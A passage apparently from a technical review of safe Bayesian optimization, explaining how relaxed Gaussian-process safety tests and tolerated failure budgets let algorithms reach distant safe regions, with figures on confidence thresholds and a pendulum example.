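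Wei and colleagues cross gaps with the relaxed safety test mentioned earlier. A choice passes if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ h. The user chooses a probability α, and β is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. When α is below one half, β is positive, so the algorithm can search several separate safe regions.

Permitting a small violation rate is usually not enough to reach a distant safe choice. Far from all data, a typical Gaussian process has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, it gives each distant choice a 50% chance of being safe. If the user requires 90%, the estimate has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, and no distant choice passes. The algorithm can reach these choices only if the user accepts about a 50% chance of a violation or has better prior knowledge. Wei and colleagues defend the relaxed test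 by arguing that experts have often narrowed the range so much that many random choices would be safe.

Methods such as Safe-BOCP, which adjust β to hold the violation rate at a target, may also cross a gap, but the target has to allow for the failures along the way. Baumann and colleagues mention a compromise in which the user sets a maximum number of failures in advance. The right number depends on how serious a failure is. If an experimenter can set a fallen pendulum upright again, it may be worth accepting EIC's ten falls to save a hundred trials.
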